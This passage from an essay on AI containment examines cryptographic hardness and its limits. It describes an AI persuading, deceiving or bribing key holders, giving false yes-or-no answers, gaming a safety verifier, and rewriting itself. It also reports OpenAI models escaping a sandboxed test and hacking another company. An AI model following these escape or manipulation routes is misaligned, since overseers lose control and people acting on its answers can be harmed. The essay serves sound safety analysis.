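| 6 | Quantum-advantage claims | Classical computers have overturned several, and a quantum computer removes the obstacle | Operators can't easily check the answers |

Information-theoretic methods come first because their security doesn't depend on how good the AI is at finding algorithms. Naor lists the main ones as encryption with a one-time pad, authentication with a one-time key, and joint computation over private channels in which most participants are honest. Terrisse's three-computer box uses the last of these.

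Their practical demands vary a great deal. A one-time pad for the stored weights of Llama-3-8B would take about 16 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of the eight billion parameters. That would fit on a cheap memory stick, but the operators would have to keep the pad separate from the encrypted weights. They also couldn't run the model without combining the two or using a method like Terrisse's.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai (2024) note with some surprise in *Open questions* that authentication needs a much shorter secret key. Suppose an operator and a machine share two secret random numbers, a and b. The operator sends a command m with a tag, which is the remainder when a × m + b is divided by a prime p. An AI that intercepts the message can't work out a, because every possible a fits the tag for some value of b. Its best forgery of a different command succeeds with probability 1/p. If p is close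 to 2^128, that probability is below 10^-38, however much the AI can compute. The key is only two numbers, but b must be new for every command.

The order of the next two rows is more debatable. By Naor's and Goldwasser and Kalai's standards, unstructured LWE is better than AES, because it is a simple, scheme-independent problem with a worst-case reduction, while AES has only its record of resisting attack. But LWE encryption needs Cryptomania, and AES needs only Minicrypt. If AES failed, operators could switch to a cipher with a different design, whereas LWE has few substitutes. Symmetric ciphers also have large margins. The attack that Claude found covers seven of AES-128's ten rounds, and AES-256 has fourteen. The attack needs the encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take about 1.3 million years to collect at 10^18 a second. One list of what might survive AI,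 in the NIST forum discussion *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, also started with long symmetric keys and long hashes.

Structured lattices rank above factoring and elliptic curves even though Anthropic's new quantum attack applies to some of them, because at the key sizes in use that attack needs vastly more steps than Shor's algorithm. The undisclosed weaknesses are another reason for caution about factoring and elliptic curves. These weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, which mainly replace factoring and elliptic curves, so they are probably in one or both of the two, but nobody has confirmed this. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies didn't say in their statement whether elliptic curves are affected.

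Quantum-advantage claims come last partly because the problems behind them were never meant to keep anything secret. For the hardest random circuits, nobody can calculate how likely each output string should be, so the operators, like Grouse in Pessiland, would have a hard problem but no answer to check against.

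## If the assumption holds, is the AI contained?

Suppose the operators choose a good option from the ranking above, and the AI can't compute f. A hardness-based guarantee also requires that the AI can't do harm without computing f. No theorem about f can establish this, because it depends on everything else the AI might do and on the machine the operators actually built.

The total risk is at most the chance that the AI computes f plus the chance that it does harm some other way. One random guess at a 128-bit key has about a 3 × 10^-39 chance of succeeding. If the AI also has a 1 percent chance of doing harm without the key, the total risk is about 1 percent, and using a 256-bit key doesn't noticeably reduce it.

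Cryptographers can often prove by a reduction that reading a message requires solving a certain problem. Nobody knows how to write such a reduction for harm in general, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm. Christiano came closest, by treating any detectable effect of the encrypted computation as a way to tell two ciphertexts apart. His argument no longer applies once the operators decrypt the output.

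### Ways around a sound cipher

A security proof describes a computer that takes an input and returns an output. A real computer also takes time, draws power and gives off radio waves, and all of these may depend on the secret. During the Second World War, Bell engineers showed the US Army that one of its cipher machines had this problem. They recorded the machine's stray signals from a building across the street for about an hour and recovered roughly three quarters of the original text. Switching the machine to one-time tapes, a form of one-time pad, wouldn't have helped, because the signals came from the text itself.

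Mistakes in making or using a system can also undo a sound cipher. In 1942 Soviet printers produced some one-time pads twice, and American codebreakers later read parts of about 3,000 messages. This didn't contradict Shannon's theorem, which requires that nobody reuse a key. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the software that handled encryption for much of the web. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which sometimes contained secret keys. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a sandboxed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (ABC News, 2026) and *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* (Sinkewicz, 2026) both report this containment failure, and neither mentions a broken hardness assumption.

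Human attackers have long preferred such routes. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern cites Edward Snowden's leaks, which showed that the NSA tampered with hardware, stole keys or obtained them by legal order, collected data where it was unencrypted, and exploited bugs that the public didn't know about. Gwern concludes that the hardness of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

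Someone also has to hold the key, unless the operators are willing to lose whatever it protects. An AI that can persuade, deceive or bribe the key holder doesn't need to compute f. Yudkowsky tested this by playing a confined AI and trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on containment research, he often succeeded, though not always. A few games between people are weak evidence about superintelligence, but the gatekeepers' losses are more informative than their wins. If a person can sometimes talk his way out, a far more capable AI probably can too, and it may also persuade gatekeepers who resisted a person.

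Even if every key is secure, the AI's output can still mislead the people who read it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) note that total isolation would mean giving up the benefits of the AI, while any communication with it carries some risk. One proposal they cite is to allow only yes-or-no answers. That makes manipulation harder, but even a one-bit answer can do damage if people act on it. If doctors ask whether a new drug is safe and the AI falsely answers yes, it can harm patients who are prescribed the drug without breaking any encryption. Encryption can't expose the lie, though a proof or an independent test could.

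### Are there natural boxes?

The gap between computing f and doing harm would matter less if harm itself required solving a hard problem. The Pebblebed essay argues along these lines that hard problems are so common outside cryptography that AIs will probably be boxed in, as people are, even if nobody builds a box. It disputes the assumption of almost unlimited computational ability, which it says discussions of superintelligence usually make before going straight to whether the AI could seize the power grid or deceive people into serving it.

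If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence can't have a fast algorithm that solves every instance of the travelling salesman problem exactly, so it wouldn't be omnipotent. But it might still be able to plan a good route.

Gwern's main reply is that the theorems concern exact solutions, general methods and worst cases, while most real tasks require none of these. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length, which is less than five extra kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre trip. Researchers have also solved a problem with 85,900 cities exactly. A shipping company can use a route that is slightly longer than the shortest one, and so could an AI moving supplies for a harmful project.

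An AI can also change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow markings on the floor, so its designers don't have to solve vision in general. More hardware helps too, but how much depends on the problem. If the work grows as n^3, where n is the length of the input, a million times more computation lets a machine handle inputs 100 times longer. If the work grows as 2^n, the same increase adds only about 20 to n. Gwern's point about resources is therefore strong for polynomial problems and weak for the exponential searches needed to break a cipher.

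Others have used complexity to argue that AI can't improve itself quickly. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, suggested that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that the AI could do better by copying itself.

Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares a 2016 chess program rated 3358 with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2882. Under the usual rating formula, the program would be expected to score about 94 percent of the points. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Neither player can solve chess, but the program can win without doing so. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's similar point that robots would only need imperfect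 rules of thumb that were better than ours to defeat humanity.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* objected that complexity is still "a decent heuristic" for how difficult a task is, especially if one considers approximate answers to average cases. This is a fair amendment, but it makes the argument for natural boxes much harder to complete, since someone would have to show that even a rough solution to a typical case is infeasible for every way of doing serious harm.

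A cipher is designed so that almost every key should be hard to find and an approximate key is useless, so Gwern's shortcuts don't break a good one. But when an AI tries to persuade a committee, run a profitable business or find a bug in a program, a partly successful method may be enough, and the AI can move on if one target proves too difficult. The Pebblebed essay's analogy with cryptography supports building cryptographic barriers, but it doesn't show that tasks like these are as hard as breaking a cipher.

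### The benefits of P = NP without the algorithm

Lance Fortnow has described a world, which he calls Optiland, where AI is enormously capable and people get the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. In 2022 he argued that machine learning was moving us toward that world, although it still failed at adding long lists of numbers and was far from being able to check the informal proofs in his papers.

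Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) describes how much changed in less than five years. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems. Theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth seven million, because a fast algorithm for NP could find proofs for the other six. AI has since produced a computer-checked proof about one of them, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, without any such algorithm. Fortnow writes that he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself. He now asks what P = NP would let anyone do, besides break codes, that they can't already do by other means.

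His question is rhetorical, and AI still can't solve every practical problem. But if he is even roughly right, P ≠ NP stops an AI from breaking codes and does little else to limit it. Operators in Optiland could be right about every assumption behind their cipher and still face a system that outperforms them at research, planning and negotiation.

Fortnow wrote this on 4 November 2026, a month before Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. His brief remark about keeping cryptography might therefore be too optimistic, but the weaknesses don't affect the rest of his argument.

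### Could an overseer predict the harm?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that it is impossible in general to determine from an AI's program whether running it will do harm, so operators could not rely on such a check if a lock left other routes open. Their proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it for all programs and inputs.

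The proof takes any program T and any input I and constructs a new program that runs T on I in isolation, then does something harmful if T stops. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. A checker that could correctly predict harm for every program could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

For example, T might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and stop only if it finds one. Predicting whether the new program is dangerous would then require settling the conjecture. A perfect checker would have to settle every conjecture of this kind.

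*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct version. Suppose a verifier could correctly judge every AI. An adversary could build an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if approved and behaves well if rejected, so the verdict is wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it can perform at least one harmful action. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm can decide every case correctly.

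### Running only what can be checked

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that operators can choose which program to run, so they don't have to judge arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, even though no method can predict every program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

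CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would have to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that such restrictions would make an AI useless for problems like epidemics and climate change.

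CSER's logic is right, because the theorem rules out a checker that is correct about every program, but not one that approves only programs with a proof of safety, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems. Such a checker will refuse some safe programs, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. The halting problem doesn't determine how much usefulness the operators would lose, which is a practical question.

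Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate checks, which in the best case would have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. That wouldn't be a serious defect, since a random guess at a cipher's key also has a small chance of succeeding. But nobody knows how to get the error rate for predicting harm anywhere near 10^-39. An average error rate is also a poor measure of the risk from an AI that can look for the cases in which the check fails.

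The paper illustrates this difficulty with busy beavers. Among simple machines with the same number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that even with five states the answer was unknown, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. The best candidate, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined which five-state machines stop, using a computer-checked proof, and confirmed that the 1989 candidate is a busy beaver.

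As CSER says, particular programs can be checked even when the general problem is undecidable. But settling a question about programs with five states took 35 years, and a frontier AI has far more states.

### Checks that would take too long

Undecidability isn't the main obstacle for the AI systems that people build. Melo and colleagues point out that a standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so its behaviour is decidable. If its inputs are L bits long, an inspector can run it on all 2^L inputs and judge each output. The published version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), recommends building AI from components proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof, instead of trying to certify an arbitrary finished system.

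Trying all the inputs is infeasible. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 2^2172 possible prompts of 128 tokens, the length used in the encrypted experiment. Testing them all would take far longer than trying every key of a 256-bit cipher. There may be much better methods than exhaustive testing, just as there may be much better attacks on a cipher, but until someone finds one, the overseer also faces an infeasible computation.

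Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the output instead. A judging program examines each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard reply. This is guaranteed to work for any model that always stops, provided the judge is correct. Writing a correct judge is the difficult part, because it would have to encode what people mean by harm.

The filter is less useful for agents. An agent calls a model repeatedly and feeds the results back into it, so a filter that approves every output might still miss a harmful plan spread over many steps. If the loop never ends, there may also be no final result to check. Melo and colleagues propose forcing every system to stop after a limited number of steps. They stress that this only makes it possible in principle to determine whether an AI is aligned with human goals, and doesn't make it aligned.

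Filters also have limits for models that do stop. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves, under cryptographic hardness assumptions, that no efficient filter outside the model can reliably prevent harmful content for every language model. A filter can still block many ordinary attempts at misuse. But operators who rely on hardness assumptions to contain an AI also have to accept that similar assumptions limit how well they can screen its communications.

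### An AI that rewrites itself

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that the problem remains in another form even if programs are required to stop. He accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle check one fixed, finite system, though it might be infeasible. But no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds for all possible finite systems. He also proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety.

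He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, but his theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A program could rewrite itself every day so that it prints the next whole number. What it computes would never stop changing, yet it is easy to prove that every future version would only print a number. As with the halting problem, some cases can be proved even though no single method works for all of them.

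The practical version of his warning is more convincing. If an AI can rewrite itself freely, a certificate for its current version doesn't cover later ones. Operators could allow only changes that come with a new proof, but this would block every improvement that nobody can prove safe, possibly including most of the useful ones. He argues that adding a second AI to supervise the first doesn't remove the difficulty either, because a supervisor capable enough to understand a general AI would itself need checking. Debate and interactive proofs avoid part of this regress by letting a weaker verifier check particular claims, but neither certifies everything a system will ever do.

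### Raising the cost of an attack

Operators can use imperfect containment. Vermeer and Heitzenrater wrote a report for RAND, an American think tank. In an article about it, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they treat limits from computation, information theory and physics as building blocks for ordinary security engineering. They don't claim that perfect containment is possible, but they hypothesize that safeguards can delay an AI, make attacks require more resources and increase the chance that someone notices them.

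In one example, Alice wants to send Bob a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. The example first assumes that AIvan has modest abilities, such as finding stored keys, then gradually adds more, up to inventing new physics. The defenders respond by moving keys offline, shielding the equipment, using post-quantum encryption and finally switching to a one-time pad. The later measures don't replace the earlier ones, because a one-time pad is no help if AIvan can read the message off Alice's screen.

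*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that people have already defeated many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached industrial machines in Iran that had no internet connection, and people can be tricked into bypassing shielding or encryption. It also argues that defenders probably couldn't protect enough of the world, since power stations, water supplies and weapons could all be targets. These are good objections to relying on the safeguards alone, but weaker objections to using them, since a safeguard that sometimes fails can still stop some attacks.

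The commentary is more favourable to requiring several people to act together. Suppose an AI needs three key holders to cooperate, approaches them one at a time, and gives up at the first refusal. It has the same independent chance of persuading each person, and half of those who refuse report the attempt.

| Chance of persuading each person | AI gets all three keys | Someone reports it |
|---|---|---|
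| 10% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 44% |
| 90% | 73% | 14% |

At 10 percent, an attempt is about 500 times as likely to expose the AI as to succeed, but at 90 percent, three people are a poor defence. Nobody knows which row would describe a superintelligence, and the real risk may well be higher because an argument that convinces one key holder could also convince the others. Still, the safeguard is easy to add and would help against an AI that is only moderately persuasive.

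A hardness assumption can close a route that the AI could otherwise use undetected. If AIvan can break Alice's cipher, it can copy the encrypted message and read it without leaving a trace. If it can't, it has to approach a person, tamper with a machine or look for a leak, and defenders have at least some chance of detecting each of these. This helps only if someone is watching the other routes, and it helps less if one of them is easy, since a strong optimizer will take the easiest route it can find.

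Engineers can include a guarantee based on computational hardness in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an encrypted box, the hardness assumption would support the claim that nobody can learn the AI's thoughts from the host's encrypted data. The engineers would need separate evidence about the software, the shielding, the key holders and what people do with the answers. An extra month of testing those parts would probably reduce the risk more than adding another 128 bits to the key.
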